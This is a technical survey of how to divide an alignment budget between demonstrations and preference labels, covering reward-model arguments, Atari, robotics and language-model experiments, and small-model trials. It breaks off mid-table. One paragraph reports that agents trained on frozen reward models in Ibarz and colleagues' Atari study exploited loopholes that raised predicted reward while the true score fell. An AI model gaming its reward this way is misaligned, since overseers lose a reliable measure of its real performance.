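The argument depends on more than human skill at judging. A reward model must also be able to learn the judging rule from a limited number of labels more easily than a policy could learn to write well from those same labels. It isn't obvious that it can, because all its information about human judgement comes from the labels, and scoring rollouts adds none. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under ideal conditions, policy optimization on a reward model ends at the same policy as fitting the labels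 directly. The conditions are that reward models and policies can express the same preferences and that training always finds the exact optimum.

Their experiments came out differently. They trained Pythia models, a family of open language models, to summarize Reddit posts. In the direct version, DPO trained the policy on human-labelled pairs. In the two-step version, a reward model learned from the same pairs, the policy wrote 25 summaries for each prompt, and DPO trained the policy on the summaries the reward model ranked highest and lowest. Both versions started from the same SFT model. With GPT-4o judging, the two-step version's win rate was about 10 to 12 points higher, and the gap stayed roughly constant with smaller fractions of the labels.

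After testing five other explanations, Swamy and colleagues favour one that requires two conditions. The rule for judging answers must be simpler than the rule for writing the best ones, and the reward model must need fewer examples to learn simple rules than complicated ones. The reward model can then learn a simple judging rule from the labels, and policy optimization has to search only among policies that are best under some simple rule of this kind. DPO has to search among all policies using the same labels, which is harder.

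Two results fit this account. Reward models much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries nearly as well as reward models of the policy's size, which suggests that judging summaries is the simpler task. The two-step version's win rate hardly rose when added prompts gave it nearly three times as much training data, so extra data doesn't explain the gap.

The researchers also removed the difference in difficulty between writing and judging in two ways. They first cut the summaries to two words, which made writing about as simple as judging, and the two-step version gained about one point at most. They then replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, which scores a summary by how many words it shares, in order, with a human-written reference summary, and the two-step version gained nothing. Neither task is easier under ROUGE-L, because a judge needs the reference to compute the score and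 a writer who has the reference can copy it.

This is good evidence for the mechanism, but it comes from summarization alone. It also compares two uses of the same preference labels, so it can't show how many demonstrations would be as useful as those labels. When judging is as hard as writing, as when an annotator can check a proof only by working it out again, a comparison takes nearly as much effort as a demonstration and still yields at most one bit of information. Swamy and colleagues also expect the advantage to vanish with unlimited labels, since enough comparisons would specify both how to judge and how to write.

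### When no sampled answer is good

Even an excellent annotator can only rank the answers they are shown. If one in a thousand of the current policy's answers is good, 500 comparisons will include about one good answer, and nearly all the labels will record which of two bad answers is better.

Ibarz and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations and comparisons used to train agents on nine Atari games without access to the score. An expert game tester recorded the demonstrations, and an annotator compared pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long, from the agent's own play. The full schedule had 6,800 comparisons, 500 at the start and the rest spread through training. Other runs used half, a quarter or a sixth as many comparisons, with all the demonstrations, a fifth of them or none. The annotator was usually a program that used the true score, which made so many runs practical.

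Without demonstrations, agents made no progress in Montezuma's Revenge or Private Eye, however many comparisons they received. Both games require long exploration before the agent achieves anything, so the clips being compared showed almost no good behavior to prefer. In Q\*bert, an agent with demonstrations and about 1,100 comparisons did better than one with 6,800 comparisons and no demonstrations. A fifth of the demonstrations, usually a single game, improved performance significantly, and half did about as well as all of them.

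Demonstrations typically halved the human time needed to reach a given level of performance. That estimate counts only the time spent on comparisons, but recording the demonstrations added little. The Beamrider demonstrations, for example, total roughly 43 minutes of play, while 3,400 comparisons at a few hundred an hour would take about ten hours.

Comparisons let agents outperform their demonstrators. Agents trained on both demonstrations and comparisons beat pure imitation in seven of the nine games with about 1,000 comparisons. They reached superhuman scores in Pong and Enduro, which perfect imitation of a human player could not achieve.

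Each kind of label also made results worse in at least one game. In Enduro, where the expert played relatively poorly, demonstrations lowered the agent's performance. In Private Eye, adding comparisons to imitation made the agent much worse, unless the researchers also generated automatic labels that ranked the expert's clips above the agent's early ones. Human annotators did clearly worse than the program in three games, partly because their attempts to reward promising behaviour trapped the agent in pointless repetition.

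The timing of comparisons mattered too. When Ibarz and colleagues froze finished reward models and trained new agents on them, agents in three games learned to exploit loopholes that raised the predicted reward while the true score fell. Annotators who labelled clips during training could mark such behaviour down as soon as it appeared.

### Demonstrations first, then chosen questions

Montezuma's Revenge gives a strong reason to begin with demonstrations. Robotics researchers have made a more formal argument for doing so, in which demonstrations give a rough idea of what a person wants and comparisons refine it. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (Palan, Landolfi and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method as DemPref, and *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (Bıyık, Losey and colleagues, 2020) extended it.

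The method assumes that a person scores a robot's movement $\xi$ by a weighted sum of known features, $R(\xi) = \omega \cdot \Phi(\xi)$. For a robot arm, $\Phi$ might list its distance from the goal, its height above the table and its distance from an obstacle. The robot has to learn the weights $\omega$. It starts with a belief that treats all weights as equally plausible and updates that belief on the demonstrations $\xi_1, \dots, \xi_L$:

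$$b_0(\omega) \propto P(\omega)\,\exp\Big(\kappa_D\, \omega \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{L} \Phi(\xi_i)\Big).$$

Weights that score the demonstrated movements highly become more plausible. The constant $\kappa_D$ is the demonstrator's assumed reliability, and a low value keeps the belief about the weights broad.

The robot then asks the person to compare two movements. It chooses the question $Q$ with the largest expected information gain, which for an answer $q$ is

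$$I(\omega; q \mid Q) = H(q \mid Q) - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\big[H(q \mid \omega, Q)\big].$$

$H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is large when the robot can't predict the answer. The second is large when the person would find the choice difficult, so subtracting it steers the robot away from such questions. For example, a car learning how fast to merge might start with only a range for its owner's preferred speed, 20 to 30 miles an hour. Asking whether 24.9 is better than 25.1 would split that range in half, but the owner can't tell the difference. After each answer the robot updates its belief and picks the next question.

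Bıyık and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop asking for comparisons, which is when no possible question's expected information exceeds its cost. The rule doesn't cover how many demonstrations to collect before switching to comparisons, which the researchers leave for future work.

A separate argument supports putting the demonstration first. A demonstration teaches the same amount whenever it arrives, because the person gives it without regard to the robot's uncertainty. The robot can tailor its questions to what it already knows, so it can choose better ones after the demonstration. This is hard to dispute for a single question but less certain for a series, because the robot picks each question greedily, and the best individual questions may not form the best series. In simulations with one demonstration and 15 questions, repeated 100 times in each of four settings, putting the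 demonstration first was consistently better, though only slightly. Having a demonstration at all mattered much more than when it came, especially in the first few questions.

The 2019 version of DemPref chose questions by a criterion other than information gain, one that gives its highest value to a pair of identical movements. Bıyık and colleagues had 15 people answer questions chosen by each criterion in two simulated tasks, and 12 people answer them in a task with a real robot arm. In all three tasks, participants found the questions chosen for information gain significantly easier.

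All this assumes a reward with a handful of weights on features the designer already knows. A language model's reward model has millions or billions of parameters, and developers can't update an exact belief over them, so they have to approximate how much information a question would give. The ordering argument also assumes that the developer doesn't choose what gets demonstrated. A developer who chooses which prompts to send to writers can target demonstrations too, and could sensibly buy more of them after comparisons reveal a weak spot.

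### How many comparisons one demonstration replaces

Palan and colleagues measured how many comparisons one demonstration could replace in three simulated tasks: driving on a highway, landing a spacecraft and reaching with a robot arm. They scored each run by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true ones. One demonstration followed by 10 comparisons did as well as 30 comparisons alone for driving, 35 for landing and 20 for reaching. The first demonstration therefore replaced 10 to 25 comparisons.

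Demonstrations after the first were less useful. Three demonstrations helped more than one in the landing task, but in the driving task they did so only early on. In the reaching task, where good demonstrations are hard to produce, three gave worse results than one because poor examples led the robot to assign high probability to the wrong weights.

A study with a real robot arm gives a second estimate of how many comparisons equal one demonstration. Fifteen people trained the arm once with five demonstrations and once with one demonstration and 15 comparisons. Palan and colleagues had picked these numbers because a simulated user taught the robot about equally well with either, which makes the last four demonstrations equivalent to about 15 comparisons, or roughly four each. The real users judged the robot trained with the mixture significantly better at the task. Many said they had struggled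 to steer the arm from a keyboard, and some robots trained on demonstrations alone never reached for the goal. However, participants didn't find the mixed method any easier, and several complained about waiting about 45 seconds for each new question.

In language models, one early comparison favoured demonstrations by a much wider margin. Shaikh, Lam and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models with Demonstrated Feedback*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to write emails in one person's style. Their method, DITTO, first fine-tunes the model on a few demonstrations. It then repeatedly samples new answers and trains with DPO on pairs that rank a demonstration above a sample, or a later model's sample above an earlier one's. This turns a handful of demonstrations into many preference pairs without further human labelling.

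One of the researchers wrote four demonstrations and also labelled 500 pairs of the model's answers. DPO on pairs from the original model brought no improvement relative to DITTO, even with all 500 labels. Pairs from a model already fine-tuned on the four demonstrations gave better results, but 500 labels still weren't enough to match DITTO. Taken at face value, each demonstration was worth more than 125 comparisons. The failure with the original model resembles the one in Montezuma's Revenge, since none of the answers being compared sounded like the researcher.

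That figure is a poor basis for a budget. It comes from one annotator, who was also one of the researchers, and from win rates over 20 pairs. The goal was to match personal style, which four emails show directly but a choice between two generic emails barely reveals. DITTO also drew fresh samples throughout training, while the method trained on comparisons used a fixed set of labelled pairs. In another of the paper's tests, DITTO's win rate fell from 70.1% to 57.3% when it drew all its samples at the start, so part of its lead over the 500 labels may come from resampling.

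In DITTO's own results, returns diminish after the first few demonstrations. On emails and blog posts by ten authors, its win rate was 11.9% higher in relative terms with three demonstrations than with one, and 15.4% higher with seven than with one.

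## Measured splits between demonstrations and preference labels

DITTO and the simulated robots gained most from their first few demonstrations. If ordinary training follows the same pattern, a developer should stop buying demonstrations early and spend the rest of the budget on preference labels. Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter tested this in *Balancing the Budget*, with more than 1,000 training runs that divided fixed budgets in different ways.

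### The experiment

The researchers started from base models, which are pretrained but have had no alignment training. These were Meta's Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. Budgets ranged from 100 to 20,000 examples, with SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%. For example, a 25% share of 10,000 examples meant SFT on 2,500 demonstrations, then DPO on 7,500 preference pairs. All runs used LoRA and made two passes over the data at each stage. Some comparisons replaced DPO with KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), a related method that can learn from single answers marked good or bad. These showed similar patterns.

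| Task | Demonstrations | Preference labels | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization | Summaries of Reddit posts | Human choices between two summaries | Win rate against reference summaries, judged by GPT-4o |
| Helpfulness | Top-rated answers in the HelpSteer datasets | Best-rated against worst-rated answer | Win rate against reference answers, judged by GPT-4o |
| Instruction following | Model-written answers | Model-made pairs | Share of instructions followed, checked by code |
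| Grade-school maths | GPT-4o solutions with the right final answer | Sampled solutions scored by GPT-4o | Share of GSM8K test problems solved |

The researchers counted each demonstration and each preference pair as one example and treated prompts as free, so the main results assume that a demonstration costs the same as a preference pair. They never used the same prompt in both stages, because reusing prompts had given worse results in early trials.

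### Which split won

Below about 1,000 examples, SFT alone did best. Above that, mixtures did better, and the proportion of preference labels in the best mixtures rose with the number of examples. The researchers suggest about three preference labels per demonstration, an SFT share of 25%. They conclude that mixtures clearly help above 10,000 examples, so the range between 1,000 and 10,000 is best seen as a gradual transition.

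A likely reason for SFT's advantage on small budgets is that a model learns less from each preference label. In a blog post about the work, Raghavendra says preference training has a weaker signal per example. A developer who allocates 25% of a 400-example budget to SFT has only 100 demonstrations to establish the basic behaviour, and the 300 comparisons can't make up for the missing demonstrations.

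The 1,000-example threshold is much less certain than the general trend. Wang and colleagues reused most of the same datasets and found that the ranking of splits kept changing at budgets below 5,000, especially for Llama on instruction following and Qwen 2.5 on maths. On summarization, SFT lowered the Qwen models' scores at small budgets and raised them at larger ones. Wang and colleagues scored summaries by word overlap with a reference, so the two studies' results aren't directly comparable. Even so, their findings give a small team reason to treat "demonstrations only" as a default to check against the untrained model.

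The most striking result in *Balancing the Budget* concerns larger budgets. On summarization, helpfulness and maths, 5,000 examples with a 25% SFT share did about as well as 20,000 with a 75% share. Converting the shares into counts makes this more surprising:

| Budget | SFT share | Demonstrations | Preference labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 25% | 1,250 | 3,750 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 15,000 | 5,000 |

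The larger budget contains more of both kinds of data, so an extra 13,750 demonstrations and 1,250 preference labels made little or no difference. The models may have learned nearly all they could from either kind of data, in which case the split hardly mattered. Heavy SFT may also have left them less able to benefit from preference training. In several other cases, a well-divided budget beat a badly divided one two to five times its size, which is harder to explain by saturation alone.

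For maths, a simpler explanation may be that many demonstrations repeated the same problems. Wang and colleagues count about 7,500 demonstrations from GSM8K, the benchmark that supplied the maths problems. Raghavendra and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o solutions per problem, so 15,000 demonstrations would include many second solutions. A buyer who paid for demonstrations on 15,000 different problems might gain more from them.

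### The cold start

Fewer demonstrations may be better at large budgets, but preference training without any failed on the small models. Given enough data, the larger models improved on instruction following and summarization, but only modestly on maths. The poor result of preference training without demonstrations is called a cold start.

To find out how many demonstrations would fix the problem, the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 examples, of which 1,000 (10%), 100 (1%) or none were SFT demonstrations. They tested both DPO and KTO on maths and instruction following. Small amounts of SFT helped on both tasks, gradually for instruction following and much more sharply for maths.

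The researchers then read 50 of the models' answers to GSM8K problems. For each one they recorded whether the final answer was right, whether it contained any step-by-step reasoning and whether it followed the exact format that the prompt requested. They didn't check whether the individual steps were correct. The base model often replied with a single word or phrase, even though the prompt asked for numbered steps. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, it attempted more steps but still missed the format and solved few additional problems. When 1,000 of the 10,000 examples were demonstrations instead, the model largely followed the format and solved far more problems.

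One published example shows the difference. A shopper chooses between a pair of boots and two pairs of heels that together cost $5 less than the boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any working. After training on 1,000 demonstrations, it set out the steps correctly but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it. The model trained only on preferences produced numbered lines that repeated the same meaningless sum. The model with both kinds of training got $104.

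The average length of the 50 answers follows the same pattern.

| Llama 8B model | Average answer length in characters |
|---|---|
| Base model | 289 |
| 1,000 demonstrations | 426 |
| 1,000 demonstrations, then 9,000 preference labels | 446 |
| 10,000 preference labels only | 568 |
| Answers in the training data | 457 |

Other researchers have seen the same failure. Wang and colleagues dropped the 0% share from their tests of unequal prices because it consistently did worse than the others. *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU* (2026) reports that DPO without SFT often failed to beat SFT alone on large models.

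A similar pattern appears when reinforcement learning replaces preference training. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* (2026) divided 20,000 examples between SFT and reinforcement learning for a model that predicts what proteins do. On data unlike the training set, the model's F1 score (1 means every prediction is right and none is missing) was 0.795 with no SFT, 0.969 with a 20% SFT share, 0.962 with 25% and 0.936 with 40%. SFT alone did poorly. The paper tested no shares between zero and 20%, so the best SFT share may be below 20%.

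### Why preference labels don't fix the form of the answers

*Balancing the Budget* attributes the cold start to DPO's penalty for drifting from the reference policy. Without SFT, the reference is the base model, so changing from answering with bare numbers to writing out solutions is a large drift.

Invented numbers show how much SFT can reduce this penalty. Suppose the base model gives a bare number 98% of the time, a correct worked solution 1% of the time and a faulty one 1% of the time. The developer wants a model that gives 97% correct solutions, 1% faulty ones and 2% bare numbers. The KL divergence of that model from the base model is

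$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.01} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.01} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.98} \approx 4.36.$$

Now suppose that SFT has already taught the model to show its working, so that it gives 49% correct solutions, 49% faulty ones and 2% bare numbers. Measured from this new reference, the divergence of the same final model is

$$0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.49} + 0.01\ln\frac{0.01}{0.49} + 0.02\ln\frac{0.02}{0.02} \approx 0.62.$$

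The penalty is about one seventh as large, although the model still gets half its worked solutions wrong after SFT. Raghavendra also argues in his blog post that a little SFT establishes the style, so preference training can then improve accuracy.

The researchers tested this explanation by lowering $\beta$, which weakens the penalty, and training the base model on 1,000 and 10,000 pairs. Maths results improved slightly, which supports the explanation, but weakening the penalty should have helped more if it were the main obstacle.

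The source of the maths pairs may explain some of the rest. The researchers sampled the answers from a Llama 3.1 8B model already fine-tuned on 1,000 demonstrations, so most pairs probably compared two worked solutions, and few contained a bare number. DPO's loss depends only on how the probabilities of the two answers in a pair change relative to each other. In the invented example, the loss is the same whether worked solutions make up 2% or 98% of the model's answers, as long as correct ones outnumber faulty ones by 97 to 1. Such pairs can teach a model which worked solution is better without teaching it to write worked solutions.

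This also complicates the comparison between the three SFT shares. The run without demonstrations used pairs that had taken 1,000 demonstrations to produce, and the budget doesn't include those demonstrations. In the 10% run, Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,000 maths demonstrations before DPO, which made it nearly a copy of the model that generated the pairs. Some of the run's advantage may come from that similarity.

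If the problem is the form of the answers, it should disappear on tasks where the form is already fixed. In *An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models*, Feng and Yang (2026) trained GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on such a task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing. The model could give only two answers, so each preference pair set the right one against the wrong one. DPO alone reached 89.46% accuracy and SFT alone 89.87%, a difference too small to interpret from single runs. The need for demonstrations therefore depends on how far the base model's usual answers are from the desired form.

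ORPO, a method that combines SFT and preference training in one stage, fits this account too. Its loss includes a term that trains the model to imitate the preferred answer, so it can teach the form directly. In *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, ORPO seemed to depend less on earlier SFT than DPO did.

### When demonstrations and labels have different prices

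The researchers also examined how the best split changes when a demonstration costs 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0.2 times as much as a preference label, by rescaling their results for Llama 3.1 8B on maths and instruction following from examples to dollars. At most of these prices, the best plan was still to start with some SFT and then spend more on preference labels. Spending mainly on demonstrations was better only when the budget was small or a demonstration was much cheaper than a label.

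The prices matter because they change what a given share can buy. Take a budget large enough for 10,000 preference labels:

| Price of a demonstration relative to a label | Demonstrations if all the money goes to SFT | Demonstrations and labels if 25% goes to SFT |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1,000 | 250 and 7,500 |
| 5 times | 2,000 | 500 and 7,500 |
| 2 times | 5,000 | 1,250 and 7,500 |
| Equal | 10,000 | 2,500 and 7,500 |
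| One fifth | 50,000 | 12,500 and 7,500 |

When a demonstration costs ten times as much as a preference label, a developer has to give up 7,500 labels to get 750 more demonstrations. That is sensible if 250 demonstrations are too few to teach the model the right form, but a poor trade once the model has learned it. Shares are a poor guide here, because the 10% SFT share that worked so well on maths meant 1,000 demonstrations, which would use up the entire budget at this cost ratio. Developers who hire experts should therefore train on small batches and read the answers to find out how many demonstrations the task needs, and only then work out the share.

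### How far these results reach

Every run in *Balancing the Budget* used a fixed set of preference pairs and no separate reward model. This made the comparison clean, because each model saw exactly the data it was allotted, but it may understate the value of preference labels. In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, the same labels were more effective when first used to train a reward model. A developer who trains one might do best with an even smaller SFT share, though *Balancing the Budget* did not test this.

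Each run also trained and tested a model on one task. A real assistant has to handle many kinds of request, and it isn't clear whether the 1,000-example threshold applies to each kind or to the whole dataset. A company with 10,000 examples spread evenly over 20 kinds of request has 500 for each. It should buy only demonstrations if the threshold applies to each kind, but mostly preference labels if it applies to the whole dataset. A whole-dataset threshold seems more plausible if the requests all call for a similar style of answer, because demonstrations for one kind would help teach that style for the others.

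GPT-4o judged summarization and helpfulness, and may favour certain styles. The summarization test also compares the model's summaries with reference summaries from the same dataset that supplied the demonstrations. A model that imitated those demonstrations perfectly would therefore win about half the time, however many it saw. Preference training isn't limited to that rate, so part of its advantage at large budgets comes from the choice of measure. This measure may suit a developer who wants to outdo the available writers, but not one whose experts already write the answers it wants.

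The case for mixing is weaker in maths, where performance can be measured objectively. Even the best mixture improved only modestly on SFT alone. The cold-start test showed large maths gains, but only over preference training without demonstrations, which is a much weaker baseline. A team that already has plenty of good worked solutions would lose little by skipping preference labels on such a task.

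LoRA may also have affected the results. On GPT-2, Feng and Yang found that adding DPO after SFT raised accuracy by 0.78 points with LoRA, from 87.70% to 88.48%, but by only 0.18 points when they trained all the weights. Full training had already reached 89.87% with SFT alone. If LoRA also limits SFT in larger models, experiments that use it will overstate the value of adding preference labels. The evidence is weak because it comes from single runs of a very small model on a classification task, but the possibility matters because every split in *Balancing the Budget* depends on LoRA.

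Wang and colleagues also found that the choice of split mattered less. In their runs, the gap between splits narrowed once budgets passed 5,000 examples, and several splits reached similar results. They used learning rates one fifth as high and usually made a single pass through the data, so how much a bad split hurts results may depend on training settings as well as on the data.

### When to stop SFT

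After deciding how many demonstrations to buy, a team still has to decide how long to train on them. Teams usually save copies of the model, called checkpoints, during SFT and keep the one with the best test score. Li, Huzhang and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Your LLMs Ready for Reinforcement Learning with Lightweight SFT*, found that this checkpoint often isn't the best starting point for reinforcement learning. By the time its score peaks, the model may have drifted so far from the base model that it has lost useful ways of answering. They call this distributional forgetting, and it can begin before the usual signs of overfitting.

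Li and colleagues recommend stopping when the model's answers are most diverse. Diversity can be measured by entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens, or by self-BLEU, which is low when the model's answers overlap little in wording. On mathematical reasoning, checkpoints with peak diversity consistently gave better results after reinforcement learning. Their training loss, AESL, which limits drift for individual tokens and short sequences, did better than choosing a stopping point by diversity.

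The result makes sense for GRPO, which learns nothing from a prompt when every rollout gets the same reward. That happens more often when a model's answers vary little, so a slightly less accurate model with more varied answers can have more room to improve.

Two other teams found the same mismatch between SFT scores and final results. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and tested them on seven maths benchmarks. In a set of Llama 3 8B runs, scores after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in scores after reinforcement learning. The SFT score of a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving through four passes over the demonstrations, but its final score stopped improving after two.

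In *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared SFT losses on logic puzzles. For one Qwen 3 model, the loss with the best score after SFT gave the worst score after reinforcement learning. They attribute such reversals to demonstrations that continue in ways the model itself almost never would. Their remedy, PEAR, gives less weight to tokens that lead into such continuations. With the same demonstrations, PEAR raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy after reinforcement learning from 13.1% to 38.3%, a larger gain than most purchases of extra labels could be expected to produce.

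Kang and colleagues also found that, in most of their experiments, two passes over half the demonstrations beat one pass over all of them, both after SFT and after reinforcement learning. Both options used the same amount of compute, but the smaller set would cost half as much to annotate. Training on only short, easy demonstrations often improved the score after SFT but worsened the score after reinforcement learning. To choose a checkpoint, they suggest measuring its loss on held-out demonstrations and how often at least one of many sampled answers is correct. Both measures predicted the final result much better than the SFT score did.

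*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (Patel, Confavreux and colleagues, 2026) differs on the length of SFT. It analyses a simple theoretical learner that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions. SFT corrects each decision, while reinforcement learning gives a reward only if all of them are right. In this model, longer SFT improved the final result, with diminishing returns. But the learner's features stay fixed after pretraining, so it can't undergo the kind of forgetting that Li and colleagues describe. The budget is also compute rather than labels, and as it grows, the best split between SFT and reinforcement learning moves back and forth instead of shifting steadily away from SFT.

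These findings on when to stop all concern reinforcement learning in which the policy generates its own answers. DPO on a fixed set of pairs doesn't rely on the policy generating varied answers, so the most diverse checkpoint may not be the best one for DPO.

### Cases where SFT adds nothing

Some models don't need demonstrations before reinforcement learning. When Kang and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen 3 base model on increasing numbers of demonstrations, its score after SFT rose substantially, but its score after subsequent reinforcement learning stayed the same. Repeating the same demonstrations made the final score worse, and in some of the paper's experiments SFT left the model well below what reinforcement learning alone achieved. In *RL Excursions during Pre-training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues trained a model from scratch and applied reinforcement learning to checkpoints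 from partway through pretraining. Reinforcement learning alone often matched SFT followed by reinforcement learning, even at early checkpoints.

These results conflict with the protein experiment, where leaving out demonstrations lowered the F1 score by 0.17. The difference probably depends on how often the base model already gets an answer right. In Patel and colleagues' model, a learner that gets each decision right with probability $P$ earns a reward on a task of $T$ decisions with probability $P^T$. For six decisions, SFT that raises $P$ from 0.5 to 0.8 increases the chance of a reward from 1.6% to 26%, making rewards about 17 times as frequent. A base model that starts at 0.8 already earns plenty of rewards to learn from.

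A developer can check this before buying any demonstrations by sampling several answers from the base model to each of a few dozen real prompts and reading them. If some answers are already good and in the right form, it is reasonable to try reinforcement learning without SFT first. If almost none are, the first money should go to demonstrations. The same check is useful before buying preference labels, but good answers are weaker evidence there that SFT can be skipped, because DPO on a fixed set of pairs does not sample new answers during training and reinforce the good ones.

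## Finding the split with trials on a small model

By reading a few dozen sampled answers, a developer can tell whether a model needs demonstrations, but not what share of the budget to spend on them. The direct way to find that share is to train the model on several splits and compare the results. Wang and colleagues tested whether a developer could run these trials on a small model and apply the result to a larger one from the same family. The best share for the small model wasn't reliably the best for the larger one, but the range of shares that came close to the best usually carried over.

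### The near-optimal region

Let $r$ be the SFT share, $N$ the size of the model, $B$ the budget and $P(N,r,B)$ the trained model's score. For a tolerance $\varepsilon$, the near-optimal region is

$$R_\varepsilon(N,B) = \big\{\, r : P(N,r,B) \ge (1-\varepsilon)\max_{r'} P(N,r',B) \,\big\}.$$

At a tolerance of 5%, it contains every share that reaches at least 95% of the best score. Its width is the gap between the highest and lowest shares in it. To measure how well the region carries over from a small model of size $N_s$ to a target of size $N_t$, Wang and colleagues use

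$$T_\varepsilon = \frac{|R_\varepsilon(N_s,B) \cap R_\varepsilon(N_t,B)|}{|R_\varepsilon(N_s,B)|},$$

the fraction of the small model's near-optimal shares that are also near-optimal for the target. Shares that suit only the target don't count, because a developer who had tested only the small model wouldn't know about them.

Some invented scores show how this works:

| SFT share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
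|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 30 | 48 | 50 | 46 | 40 |
| Large model | 62 | 80 | 77 | 71 | 64 |

The best share is 50% for the small model and 25% for the large one, so with no tolerance the transfer is zero. At a tolerance of 10%, a share qualifies on the small model if it scores at least 45, and 25, 50 and 75% all do. The threshold on the large model is 72, which only 25 and 50% reach, so the transfer is two thirds. A developer who copied the small model's best share would still get 96% of the large model's best score.

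### How wide the region is

The experiments used the same five shares as *Balancing the Budget*, with budgets of up to 15,000 examples. They covered Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters and Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. For maths and instruction following, the researchers added a 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and three Qwen 3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. Most runs used DPO after SFT, and some Llama runs used GRPO. The results below are averages over budgets of at least 5,000 examples.

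For the 8-billion Llama and 7-billion Qwen 2.5 models, 55 to 75% of the range of SFT shares fell within a 10% tolerance on most tasks. This region usually widened with model size, but it narrowed slightly for Qwen 2.5 on summarization, and its width dipped for the 14-billion model on maths. GRPO gave the same general pattern with more fluctuation, particularly on helpfulness.

Some of the widening occurs because the margin is a percentage of the score. Ten percent of 80 is eight points, while 10% of 50 is only five, so a better model gets a wider margin. Wang and colleagues checked this by giving every size the same margin in points, based on the smallest model's best score. The widening largely survived for Qwen but weakened for Llama on instruction following. It reversed for Llama on maths, where only one share fell within the margin for the 8-billion-parameter model. The wider regions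 therefore don't show that larger models are less sensitive to the split.

### Whether it carries over to larger models

High transfer could also be an artefact, because a wide target region overlaps with almost any other region. The fixed margin gives a better test because it usually narrows the target region. With this margin, near-optimal regions still transferred far better than the exact best share in three of the four combinations of model family and task. The exception was Llama on maths, where the exact best share was unusually stable across sizes, so there was little room to improve on it.

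Research on selecting training data has found a similar pattern. *From Instance Selection to Fixed-Pool Data Recipe Search for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) ranked seven methods of selecting SFT data on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, then retested them on a 7-billion-parameter model. On the larger model, the top two swapped places but scored almost the same, and the third fell to fifth. The small-model ranking was good for separating strong methods from weak ones but less reliable for ordering the strong ones.

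*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) found a more damaging reversal on grade-school maths. Li took Qwen 2.5 models that had already had alignment training and trained them further with either SFT or DPO. SFT won at 1.5 billion parameters, by 54.4% to 49.1%, and again at 3 billion. At 7 billion DPO won by 83.9% to 76.4%, so a developer who chose SFT based on the smaller models would have lost more than seven points. About half of that gap may come from formatting, because the strict scoring rejected correct answers that would have added 3.9 points to the SFT model's score. The experiment compared only all-SFT and all-DPO training, so it provides little evidence about mixtures.

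A small model becomes a less reliable proxy as the gap in size grows. In *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), the choice of training data generally affected small and large models in similar ways, even when their compute differed by a factor of 175, but this did not hold in some settings with a much smaller proxy. Wang and colleagues' largest model had only about nine times as many parameters as its proxy, so their results can't justify using a one-billion-parameter model to set the split for one with hundreds of billions. More trials on the small model wouldn't justify it either because, as *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) points out, only runs at a larger scale can show whether a result extends to that scale.

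Training settings can also change a ranking. In *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) pretrained a 125-million-parameter model on two versions of one dataset, and a slightly higher learning rate changed which version did better. With a much lower learning rate than usual, rankings of 23 datasets from small models nearly matched those from a carefully tuned one-billion-parameter model. The lower rate may not help with SFT and DPO, since the experiments covered only pretraining. In the work on splits, doubling the learning rate or training for fewer passes preserved the main trends, but this was checked only for Llama on instruction following, and a real developer would probably tune the large model separately.

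Another limit is that each model was tested on the same kind of data it was trained on. *How Post-Training Shapes Biological Reasoning Models* divided eight passes over the data between SFT and reinforcement learning. Models with large SFT shares held up on familiar data, but a little SFT followed by more reinforcement learning gave the best balance between familiar and unfamiliar data. A team that tests only familiar prompts in its sweep could therefore choose an SFT-heavy split that does worse when customers send unfamiliar ones. Adding unfamiliar prompts to the test set would reveal this at little cost.

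### The three-step procedure

Wang and colleagues turn their results into a short procedure:

1. Train the smallest model in the family with SFT shares of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, using the full budget planned for the large model each time.
2. Choose a tolerance between 5 and 10%, and find the shares that fall within it.
3. Train the large model with the midpoint between the lowest and highest of those shares.

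In the invented example, a 10% tolerance gives a region of acceptable shares from 25 to 75%, so the large model gets the midpoint, 50%. This leaves room for the region to move in either direction. Testing five shares seems to be enough, since adding the four shares halfway between them gave similar regions for Llama on maths and summarization.

The researchers tested the procedure on their existing Llama and Qwen 2.5 runs between 1 and 8 billion parameters. It picked a share inside the target's region in 94.3% of cases at a tolerance of 5% and in 97.1% at 10%. The second figure is less impressive than it looks, because a region that covers most of the range is easy to hit. A better test is whether the small-model trials beat simply dividing the budget in half:

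| Model family and task | Tolerance | Success with shares from the small model | Success with a fixed 50% share |
|---|---|---|---|
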